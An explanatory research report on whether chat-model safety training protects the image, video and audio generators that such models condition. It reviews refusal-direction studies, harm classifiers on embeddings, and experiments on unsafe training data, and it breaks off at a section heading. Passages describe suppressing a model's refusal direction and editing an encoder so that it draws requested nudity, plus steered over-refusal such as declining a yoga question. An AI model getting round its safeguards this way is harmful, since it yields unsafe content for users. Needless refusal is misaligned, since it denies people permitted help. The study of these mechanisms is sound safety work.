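# Does safety training in a language model protect the image, audio and video generators it conditions?

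## How does a language model steer an image, audio or video generator?

Image, video and audio generators are neural networks that turn a written request into a picture, a film clip or a sound. Most of them depend on a language model, which may convert the request into numbers for the generator, reword the request beforehand, or produce the picture itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with that company's products alone.

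Many of the language models that steer these generators began as chat assistants, and their developers trained them to decline harmful requests. That training teaches the model to write a refusal, which is of no use to an image generator. Whether the training still protects anyone when the output is an image, audio or video depends on what the language model passes to the generator, which differs between designs.

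The request "a boxer with a bleeding nose, slumped on his stool between rounds" contains a little violence. A sports magazine could print that picture, but a cautious content filter might still flag it.

### A text encoder feeding a diffusion model

In the most common open design, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model takes those vectors as input while it generates the image.

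The encoder splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a vector called an embedding (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token. The boxer prompt becomes a table of perhaps fifteen rows, one per token. The encoder's layers mix information between words, so the row for "nose" also carries something of "bleeding". Deleting the row for "bleeding" would not reliably take the blood out of the request.

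The diffusion model starts from random noise. At each step it estimates which part of the current image is noise and removes some of it. It usually works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps in its full version and four in a faster distilled one, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). Flow-matching models are newer but work in much the same way, so this report counts them as diffusion models.

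Steering this process with a prompt is called conditioning, and it happens through attention. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, a safety benchmark for image generators, write out the operation for Stable Diffusion, an early and much-studied open model. Every patch of the unfinished picture produces a query vector, and every prompt token produces a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the weights are

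$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A patch whose query resembles a token's key gives that token a large weight. The softmax makes each patch's weights add up to one, and the model then adds the weighted mix of values, $AV$, to the patch. So patches where a face is forming can draw heavily on "bleeding nose", while patches that will become the ropes of the ring mostly ignore it.

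In Stable Diffusion, text conditions the image through a separate channel called cross-attention. Newer models such as Qwen-Image-2.0 put text and image tokens through one shared transformer, so each can attend to the other at every layer. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) compared the two arrangements by training four variants from scratch on the same data. With a modern chat-trained encoder, the shared arrangement raised the score on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, from 65.52 to 68.50. With cross-attention, the same encoder did worse than an older, text-only one. A better language encoder helps only if the generator can use its output, and presumably the same is true of anything the encoder has learned about harm.

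### Classifier-free guidance

Most diffusion models also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The standard technique comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the software drops the prompt at random from some of the examples (10% of them in Qwen-Image-2.0), so a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. When drawing, the network makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

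$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + s\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

Here $\epsilon_{c}$ is the noise prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the prediction without it, and $s$ is the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans write this as $(1+w)\epsilon_{c} - w\epsilon_{\varnothing}$, with $s = 1+w$. If the prediction at some point in the image is 0.30 with the prompt and 0.20 without it, a scale of 5 gives 0.20 + 5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.70.

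At a scale of 0, the prompt has no effect. Above 1, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), the model moves its output away from the picture it would generate without a prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series adopted the method.

The formula multiplies whatever difference the prompt makes, whether harmful or harmless. It multiplies a shift towards blood, and would equally multiply a shift towards something milder if the embeddings contained one. This is part of why small changes to embeddings can alter a picture a good deal.

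### From caption matchers to chat models

Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, as its text encoder. Later systems added T5, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, or used it instead of CLIP. Neither model was trained to hold a conversation, so neither has any refusals to pass on. Several recent generators use a chat-trained language model as their encoder. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) lists the encoders below for the generators it tested.

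| Generator | Output | Text encoder | What the encoder learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | Images | CLIP and T5-XXL | Match captions to pictures; fill gaps in text |
| Wan2.2 | Video | UMT5-XXL | Fill gaps in text, in many languages |
| Qwen-Image | Images | Qwen2.5-VL | Chat about text and images |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Images | Qwen3 | Chat in text |

Developers made the switch for quality. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for using Qwen2.5-VL: it already links language to images, it remains strong at language, and it accepts images as input, which editing requires. *Z-Image* (2025) cites its encoder's proficiency in both Chinese and English. None of these reasons concerns safety.

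There is also some direct evidence that a stronger encoder helps. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), from Huawei and several universities, reports an experiment that changed only the encoder attached to a small diffusion model. GenEval scores rose from 0.603 with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.625 with 4 billion and 0.648 with 14 billion. The models were only partly trained, so the trend matters more than the scores. The paper compares the encoder to a sensor, since no later component can recover a detail that the encoder lost. By the same logic, a more capable encoder will also transmit unwanted details more faithfully.

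The way Qwen-Image uses its chat model matters a great deal for refusal. The software puts the user's prompt in the usual chat format, with a standing instruction to describe the image's colours, quantities, shapes and spatial relations. The input stops where the assistant's reply would begin. The software then passes the vectors from the chat model's last layer to a diffusion model with 20 billion parameters. The chat model has 7 billion parameters, which stay frozen while the image generator is trained.

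The chat model therefore processes the text about the boxer but generates no reply. If safety training changed only what the model writes, it would have no effect here. It could still matter if the vectors already contain the beginnings of a refusal. Whether they do depends on where in a chat model refusal forms, which is an empirical question.

### A prompt rewriter in front of the encoder

Users tend to write short prompts, and generators train on long, detailed captions. Many systems therefore put a second language model, a prompt rewriter, in front of the encoder. It might expand the boxer request into a paragraph about sweat, arena lights, a towel and a trickle of blood. It might also leave out the blood the user asked for, in which case neither the encoder nor the generator receives that part of the request.

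The prompt rewriter in Qwen-Image-2.0 started as Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model. The developers degraded detailed image descriptions into casual, incomplete prompts and trained the model to reconstruct the detailed versions. In a later round of reinforcement learning, a frozen generator drew images from the rewriter's prompts, and the rewriter earned rewards for consistency with the request, for attractive pictures and for obeying certain rules about the text. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists no reward for safety.

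*Boogu-Image-0.1* describes the full chain from request to image. A vision-language model (around 32 billion parameters in the proposed design) analyses and rewrites the request. A frozen 8-billion-parameter model encodes the result, and a diffusion model of about 10 billion parameters generates the image. The team also has the rewriter identify unsafe requests and clean them up before they go any further. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a related step, a thinking mode that uses the company's reasoning models to develop a basic prompt into a planned image.

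Unlike an encoder, a rewriter produces text, so its output can contain a refusal. Products may not make good use of this, and rewarding a rewriter only for good pictures does little to encourage refusals.

### A model that writes and draws

In a unified multimodal model, one network both reads and produces text and images. Some of these models have image tokens in their vocabulary alongside ordinary words, and each image token represents a small piece of a picture. The model predicts image tokens one at a time, as it does words, and a decoder converts them into pixels. Other unified models output embeddings, which an attached diffusion model uses to render the picture.

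The same network that would write a refusal to the boxer request also starts the drawing. Safety training on text might therefore carry over to images more easily, since mostly the same parts of the network produce both. It might not carry over if the model learned to refuse only when its next output was a word.

Developers use the word "unified" loosely. The Boogu team applies it to a system in which a frozen encoder feeds a separate diffusion model. The label is little help in judging safety, and it is more useful to know whether one component passes text, embeddings or image tokens to the next.

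Video and audio systems use the same designs. A video generator removes noise from a sequence of frames rather than a single image. An audio generator may remove noise from a compressed recording or predict sound tokens in order. A speech prompt often contains the words that the voice will say, whereas an image prompt only describes the picture.

### Refusing, recognising and being unable

"Safety" can refer to three separate properties of these systems, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

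Refusal is a model's decision to decline a request, normally expressed in text. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with replies that decline, then rewarding it for declining rather than complying.

A harm concept is an internal representation of harmful content, and a model that never refuses anything can still have one. Poppi and colleagues looked for one by comparing matched prompts, such as a man lying still on a pavement at night and a bloodied corpse on the same pavement. They averaged the difference between the two prompts' vectors over 1,000 such pairs to get a direction pointing from unsafe prompts towards safe ones. A model needs some such distinction to understand prompts, for example to tell a bleeding nose from a healthy one.

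The generator itself may be unable to produce some content. A diffusion model may fail to depict blood, however clearly the embeddings specify it, if its training images contained none or if someone has erased the concept from the model. Developers aim for this when they filter training images. The first stage of Qwen-Image's data pipeline removes sexual, violent and other offensive pictures, and Z-Image's developers use a vision-language model to score training images for unsuitable content. Such filters are imperfect, and a generator can sometimes combine permitted elements into a forbidden scene.

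A system with a chat-trained encoder might thus recognise violence perfectly well, have no means of refusing and be fully able to draw it.

Commercial products add filters that check requests before generation and results after it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks the request against policy before it reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about content policy, then monitors the input text and images and the finished picture. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI also runs safety models on output frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. If such a product declines to show the boxer, an outsider usually cannot tell which component was responsible.

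### How researchers measure safety

Researchers typically test a generator by giving it a fixed set of unsafe prompts and counting how many of the results a classifier flags. One popular set, I2P, has 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a website where people share prompts for AI images. The prompts cover seven categories, including violence, hate and sexual content. Poppi and colleagues used I2P with two classifiers, NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which covers a broader range including violence and gore. They counted an image as unsafe if either classifier flagged it.

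The attack success rate is the share of results that are unsafe. The term is slightly misleading for I2P, whose prompts come from people's ordinary use of image generators. Without added protection, the rates were 28.6% and 30.7% for two versions of Flux.1, 30.4% for Z-Image-Turbo and 38.4% for Qwen-Image. Z-Image-Turbo and Qwen-Image, which have chat-trained encoders, did no better than the Flux.1 versions, which use CLIP and T5. This result is suggestive, but the four generators also differ in their training images and in nearly everything else, so the comparison cannot isolate the encoder's effect.

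A low rate can also mean that the generator is broken, which is why studies report quality alongside it. The CLIP score measures whether a picture matches its prompt. CLIP converts the image $I$ and the text $T$ into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(I,T) = \frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

Higher is better. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a whole batch of generated images with a batch of reference images. An image-recognition network extracts features from both, and the formula compares their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

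$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

with $r$ for reference and $g$ for generated. Lower is better.

One of the control experiments by Poppi and colleagues shows why these extra numbers matter. They added a random vector, unrelated to safety, to Qwen-Image's embeddings. The attack success rate fell from 38.4% to 22.2%, but the CLIP score also fell, from 0.332 to 0.279, and FID worsened from 31.5 to 42.1. The apparent safety gain most likely came from images matching their prompts less closely, whether or not the prompts were harmful.

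The classifiers make mistakes as well. Alam and colleagues replaced Q16 with a newer classifier, LLaVA-Guard, because of evidence that Q16 was unreliable. They compared LLaVA-Guard and NudeNet together against the majority vote of three people on 250 images. Averaged over five categories, the classifiers flagged 10% of the images that people considered safe and missed 11% of those they considered unsafe. Violence was the hardest category, with 14% of safe images flagged and 17% of unsafe images missed.

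Errors of this size distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose that 2 images in 100 are unsafe and that the average error rates hold. The classifiers would correctly flag almost 2 images and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 98, so the measured rate would be close to 12%. A fall from 12% to 11% would then mean very little.

Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. OpenAI reports that its image system showed users an unsafe picture for 1.09% of test prompts with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of its two new models. Qwen-Image's rate of 38.4% is about 35 times as high, but it describes a generator with no filters, whereas OpenAI counted only the images that got past every filter. OpenAI also wrote its prompts specifically to provoke violations and used its own automated labels.

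Even within OpenAI's test, two categories of prompt had similar failure rates but very different blocking rates. For violence and gore, 83.1% of prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 16.3%, and 0.64% led to an unsafe picture that reached the user. For sexual content, the corresponding figures were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%. The failure rate alone therefore doesn't show how much of the protection came from filters.

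Quality scores have the same problem. Poppi and colleagues report plain CLIP scores, while Alam and colleagues divide theirs by the score of Stable Diffusion 3. Alam and colleagues also rescale FID between the best and worst methods in their comparison, so adding another method can change the quality scores of the rest. Video studies must also choose how many frames to inspect. Poppi and colleagues check four per clip, which could miss a brief violent moment. Differences within one study, where the prompts, classifiers and settings stay the same, are much safer to interpret than differences between studies.

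## Does a chat model still refuse when it serves as a text encoder?

On present evidence, a chat model probably doesn't refuse when it serves as a text encoder, although no one seems to have run the experiment that would settle it. An encoder writes no reply, so a refusal could affect the picture only through the encoder's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. Those vectors would have to contain the beginnings of a refusal, and the generator would have to draw something milder in response. The first condition may well hold for some generators, but there is much less reason to believe that the second does.

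### Where refusal forms in a chat model

The software wraps each request to a chat model in a template. Markers before the request open the user's turn, and markers after it close that turn and open the assistant's reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal at the markers after the request because the model processes them last, just before it begins its reply.

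They ran 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every layer $l$ and every marker position $i$, they subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless group from that of the harmful group:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t).$$

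Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the hidden state for instruction $t$. Each combination of layer and position yields one candidate. The researchers kept the candidate that most strongly controlled refusal on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and called it the refusal direction.

Adding this direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. One of Google's Gemma models, asked for the health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

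At least one model with a measured refusal direction also serves as an image generator's text encoder. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures the direction in Qwen3-8B, the encoder of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2-klein-base-9B. That study compared requests the model had refused with requests it had not, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The two groupings mostly overlap, but chat models accept some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

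Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety and content policy refusals are more similar to one another than to those for refusals over a missing ability or an unclear request. However, steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

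### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers can distinguish a model's concept of harm from its refusal signal by studying harmful requests that it accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used such cases to compare the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template. Accepted harmful requests resembled refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled accepted harmless requests by the end of the template. Information about harm thus appears a few tokens before the refusal signal. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which puts them roughly 84 degrees apart.

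In their causal test, the researchers asked a model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request, such as one for help with making a cake, could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the team's online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" here isn't refusing. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a fairly shallow way, by making words such as "No" and "Sorry" more likely. If they are right, there is less reason to expect the direction to affect a picture, which has no first word to change.

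The same research found that chat models refuse much less often when the markers after the instruction are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those markers in at least some cases. Retraining a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal representation of harm, so a model can evidently still distinguish harmful requests after it stops refusing them.

### Why the early words cannot contain a refusal

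Chat models use causal attention, in which each token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. Arditi and colleagues write one layer of such a model as

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\!\left(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\right), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\!\left(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\right),$$

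where the MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. The subscript $1{:}i$ is the important part. Nothing after position $i$ enters the calculation, at any layer.

In the boxer prompt, the hidden state for "boxer" is therefore the same whether the sentence continues "with a bleeding nose" or "with a bunch of flowers". The state for "nose" can reflect the blood, and the state for "rounds", the last word, can reflect the whole scene. But a refusal that forms at the closing markers cannot affect the states of these earlier words. A generator that received only the states for the prompt's words would get much information about harm and probably very little about refusal.

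Some of the refusal signal may begin to form in the last words of the prompt, before the markers, which would weaken the argument. The argument also does not cover encoders like T5, in which every token can attend to the whole prompt.

### Which hidden states reach the generator

Qwen-Image discards the fixed opening of its prompt template but passes the generator the encoder's vectors for the prompt and the five template tokens after it, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. Chat models form refusals at those five tokens. A chat model computes the probabilities for the first word of its reply from the last layer's vector at the last of these tokens, and Qwen-Image reads that same layer. So if the encoder would have begun its reply with "Sorry", the generator receives the vector that would have produced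 that word.

So a refusal could reach Qwen-Image's generator. Li and colleagues tested whether the content of these five tokens affects the picture. When they combined the words of one prompt with the template tokens of another, the picture still followed the words. They then averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and used that average in 40 new prompts. The median similarity between the original and altered pictures was 0.99, and the mean was 0.93. In a few cases the object changed completely, but stronger classifier-free guidance mostly corrected that.

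Oddly, the generator attends heavily to these tokens. With short prompts, 76% of the attention from image patches to text went to the five template tokens. With prompts averaging 82 tokens, the share was 29%, still far more per token than the words received. The team traced this to the generator's first two blocks. The first moves information from the prompt into the unfinished image, and the second copies some of it from the image into the template tokens, where later blocks can use it. The generator appears to use those positions as storage and to use little of what the encoder put there.

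This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary variation in the template tokens has little effect. But the prompts were harmless, so there was nothing for the encoder to refuse. Template tokens that follow a refused request could lie much further from the average.

Other generators use different layers of the language model. HunyuanVideo-1.5, a video generator, uses the third layer from the end, according to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026). *Playground v3* (2024) describes an image generator that takes hidden states from every layer of its language model and feeds each to the matching layer of its own network. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that averaging normalised vectors across all layers gave better pictures than using the last layer alone.

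How much refusal the generator receives could depend on which layers it reads, because refusal develops in stages. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, describe how a model first detects harm and then expresses refusal in its late layers, and show that it can compute a refusal without expressing it. A generator that reads only middle layers might receive the signal that a prompt is harmful but not the later signal to answer "Sorry".

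Their results also suggest that the text model has less refusal behavior to pass on than one would assume. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only relative of Qwen-Image's encoder, refused 69.0% of 313 forbidden requests, against 97.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen clearly complied with only 5.1%, and its remaining replies were incoherent or partial.

### What the generator learned to do with those states

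To train the generator, developers give it a picture and the encoder's hidden states for the picture's caption, and they adjust the generator whenever its prediction differs from the picture.

Suppose the caption of a bloody boxing photograph produces hidden states with a strong refusal component. The photograph still shows blood, so the generator learns to draw blood when it receives such states, and the refusal component becomes another sign that the picture should be violent. To learn to draw mild pictures from refusal-like states, the generator would need training data that pairs the two, and ordinary captioned photographs don't provide that pairing.

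The argument is weaker if the developers removed violent pictures before training. The generator would then not have been trained on the hidden states that violent captions produce, so its response to them would be hard to predict. Generators can fail on unfamiliar input. *Beyond Text Prompts* reports that Qwen-Image fails when given hidden states from layers before the last one. An unfamiliar violent prompt might produce a garbled picture, or a mild one that would look to a user like a refusal.

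### InGuard

If harm concepts survive in the embeddings, a simple classifier should be able to find them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, trained one on the embeddings that five open generators already compute for each prompt. The software averages the token vectors into one,

$$\bar{\mathbf{e}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{e}_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. A small network then rates the prompt for sexual content and gore, each on a scale from 0 to 5, and checks for a few copyrighted characters. It has between 5.8 million and 15.8 million parameters, which is tiny beside the encoders.

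The test used 10,000 prompts that a vision-language model wrote from real images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy. Its last column gives how often each unprotected generator produced a pornographic image from a pornographic prompt.

| Generator | Chat-trained encoder | Accuracy on sexual content | Accuracy on gore | Pornographic prompts that gave pornographic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
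| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 95.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 51.7% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plus ByT5 | 93.6% | 95.6% | 76.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 95.8% | 30.5% |
| InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 | 93.2% | 95.5% | 47.1% |

A classifier that gave every prompt the same rating would score at most 76% on sexual content and 79% on gore, so the embeddings clearly contain information about both. Yet nothing in the generators used this information to prevent harmful images, and they drew gory images for between 71.7% and 91.0% of the gory prompts. Without protection, only 44% to 57% of all results were safe, on a test set that deliberately included many risky prompts.

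Safety training may not be the reason a classifier can detect harmful content from an encoder's output. The team also built a classifier on mE5, a multilingual text encoder that is not a chat model. It scored 90.7% on sexual content and 93.7% on gore, only two or three points below the chat-trained encoders. We would expect this if any encoder must represent harmful concepts to capture the meaning of prompts.

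The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high. They were measured against labels from another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which belongs to the same family as most of the encoders. A manual audit found its labels more than 98% accurate, but the audit covered about 1,000 images, not the prompts. The training and test prompts were also produced the same way, so accuracy might be lower on prompts that people write themselves.

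A second part of the InGuard system suggests that generators use the harm concepts in a prompt's words to draw harmful images, which a classifier's success alone doesn't show. This part shifts the embeddings of a risky prompt's words away from a list of harm concepts and leaves the template tokens unchanged. Among flagged prompts that had produced unsafe images, the shift made between 29.9% and 67.6% of the results safe, depending on the generator.

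InGuard can also block a prompt outright, and it checks the picture partway through generation. With all three parts running, 97.9% to 98.8% of results were safe, counting blocked requests as safe. It interfered with 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests. The refusals come from components the team added, and the chat model only supplies information to them.

Qwen-Image-2512 and HunyuanImage-2.1 use the same chat-trained encoder, though HunyuanImage-2.1 also uses ByT5. In the table, their rates for pornographic images differ by 25 percentage points. The shared encoder's safety training can't explain that gap. The generators' training images and other design choices are more likely causes.

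### The evidence from FLUX.2 klein

However, *From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing the text encoder of FLUX.2 klein 4B affected whether the generator drew requested nudity, which suggests that refusal inside an encoder can influence the image.

The finding rests on one prompt and one random seed, so it shows at most that such an effect is possible. The effect could also come from some other change in how the encoder represents bodies and clothing, rather than from the loss of a refusal. *InGuard*'s figures for the larger FLUX.2-klein-base-9B give some reason for doubt. The model produced pornographic images for 30.5% of pornographic prompts but gory images for at least 71.7% of gory ones. A general tendency to refuse should reduce both, whereas removing nudity from the training images would mainly reduce the first. But chat models may refuse sexual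 requests more readily than gory ones, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained the same generator once with a base language model and once with its safety-trained chat version, then compared how many unsafe images each produced. Replacing CLIP with Safe-CLIP, a version retrained for safety, is not an equivalent test, because CLIP doesn't refuse requests.

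The nearest comparison is in *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton project that ran more than 300 controlled experiments on image generators. One experiment compared the base version of an encoder, T5Gemma-2B, with the version trained to follow instructions. The choice of version had "minimal impact" on tests of prompt-following and text rendering, and none of the tests measured safety. T5Gemma is also a poor stand-in for a chat model like Qwen3, because the generator uses only its encoder half, in which tokens can attend in both directions, so the argument from causal attention does not apply.

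A proper test would train the same generator from scratch three times, each time with a different encoder: a base model, a version that follows instructions but has no refusal training, and a version that also has refusal training. Swapping encoders in a finished generator would be unfair, because it was trained on only one encoder's states. The images, captions and template would have to be the same in every run. The comparison would be worth doing twice, once with violent pictures in the training data and once without. If the argument about training is right, the three encoders should give similar rates of violent images when the training data includes violent pictures. The argument supports no firm prediction for the runs without them. The test set would need many prompts and several seeds, along with harmless borderline requests such as the boxer, to reveal any over-refusal.

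The computing time needed looks manageable. Zeng and colleagues used a little over 700,000 hours on Google's TPU chips, about 2,300 per experiment, so six experiments of similar size would take around 14,000 hours. They have also released their code, data and model.

A test on an already trained generator would take far fewer resources. A researcher could add the template tokens from a request that the encoder refuses in chat to a harmless prompt and see whether the picture changes. If it did not, the result of Li and colleagues would extend to the case that matters most here.

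A fourth encoder would be worth adding to the larger experiment. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method for chat models that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together in both the prompt and the reply. An encoder trained this way might include a refusal signal in its representation of the prompt's words, which every generator receives. The generator would still have to learn to respond to that signal with a milder picture, so its training data would probably need to pair harmful captions with mild pictures.

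## How much unsafe output comes from the text encoder, and how much from the training images?

The clearest evidence comes from *No Safe Dose*, in which Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator many times, changing the share of unsafe training images or the text encoder. Filtering the images and switching to a safer encoder each removed a moderate amount of unsafe output. With both changes, about half remained. The study shows how much an encoder can matter, but not what a chat model's refusals contribute, because none of the encoders had any refusal training.

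### The share of unsafe training images

The generator, PRX, has 1.2 billion parameters and normally uses T5Gemma-2B as a frozen text encoder. PRX was trained on 7.94 million captioned images generated by other AI systems. LLaVA-Guard, the classifier that Alam and colleagues also used, flagged 96,000 of the images, or 1.2%, in nine categories that include violence, nudity, weapons and hate.

The researchers deleted the flagged images for one training run and duplicated them for others, until they made up 5% or 9.6% of the data. They also built smaller training sets. Each model generated 10,000 images from 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 unsafe ones, and LLaVA-Guard assessed the images for safety.

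| Unsafe training images | Size of training set | Unsafe output, all prompts | Safe prompts only | Unsafe prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.85 million | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 7.94 million | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5.0% | 8.24 million | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 8.64 million | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |
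| 1.2% | 100,000 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |

Every model produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time when given safe prompts. The training data made a difference only when the prompt asked for something unsafe. The paper calls these prompts adversarial, but they are not all deliberate attacks, since many came from sites such as Civitai, where people share prompts and models.

Most of the increase comes from the first percent or two of unsafe images. The team summarised the seven results with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens:

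$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}},$$

where $p$ is the percentage of unsafe training images and $q$ is the percentage of unsafe output. The curve levels off at about 27% and is already halfway up at $p = 1.2$, the share in the original data. It has four fitted numbers and only seven data points, so it is a description of these models and not much more.

The proportion of unsafe images in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million instead of 7.94 million raised the rate of unsafe output from 20.6% to 26.2%. But every run lasted 100,000 steps, so the model with the smaller set was also trained on each image about eight times as often. To test whether this repetition explained the increase, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images. The extra training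 raised its rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This is a single run, but it supports the researchers' view that the proportion matters more.

The paper also describes a "17-fold amplification" from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe output. This is misleading because nine in ten of the test prompts ask for unsafe content. On safe prompts, 0.9% of the same model's output was unsafe, slightly below the share in its training data.

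### Comparing three encoders

The researchers then retrained the generator with two other encoders, on both the filtered and the original data.

| Text encoder | 0% unsafe images | 1.2% unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| T5Gemma-2B | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The fair comparison is between CLIP and Safe-CLIP, because Safe-CLIP is CLIP with further training. T5Gemma differs from both in size, architecture and training data, any of which could affect the result. The paper's headline figure, a 42% reduction from Safe-CLIP on filtered data, is relative to T5Gemma, and the reduction relative to ordinary CLIP is 35%.

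With CLIP and the original data, the rate of unsafe output is 18.5%. Filtering the data lowers it by 3.8 percentage points, and switching to Safe-CLIP lowers it by 5.5. Doing both lowers it by 8.9 points, close to the sum of the two, and leaves a rate of 9.6%. The encoder therefore mattered a little more than the training images in this experiment. The training images would probably matter more in a dataset with a larger share of unsafe images. With T5Gemma, the rate was almost 10 points higher when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe than when none were.

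Safe-CLIP lowered the unsafe rate while the generator still worked about as well on ordinary captions. On those captions, its FID was 29.0 against CLIP's 29.2, and its CLIP score was 0.252 against 0.258. Three other classifiers also found a lower unsafe rate for Safe-CLIP than for CLIP on both datasets.

Chance is a bigger worry, because the comparison uses one training run for each combination. Across five training seeds and five drawing seeds, the 0% T5Gemma model's rate varied from 11.4% to 20.1%, so the 1.9-point gap between T5Gemma and CLIP could easily be noise. The gap between CLIP and Safe-CLIP is more reliable, mainly because it also appears with the original data, where the repeated T5Gemma runs varied only from 20.6% to 22.9%. The published table of repeat runs may contain a mistake, because for both models the first row and the first column hold the same five numbers. Two later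 training runs of the 0% model both gave 15.6%.

Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to move the embeddings of unsafe captions towards those of safe ones. This changes the embedding space and has little in common with refusal training. Refusal training seems to leave a chat model's concepts of harm largely intact, whereas Safe-CLIP's training blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless. Like CLIP, the version of T5Gemma that the team used had no instruction training, so it had no refusals to pass on.

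This difference matters because each generator was trained from the start on its own encoder's embeddings. If Safe-CLIP's embeddings still clearly distinguished a bloody boxing match from a bloodless one, a generator trained on the original data could have learned the distinction, and its rate of unsafe output should have risen back towards CLIP's. The rate stayed 5.5 points lower, which suggests that Safe-CLIP's embeddings had lost some of the information. A generator could probably learn to ignore a refusal signal more easily, because the embeddings would still contain the content of the request.

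### Why filtering leaves so much unsafe output

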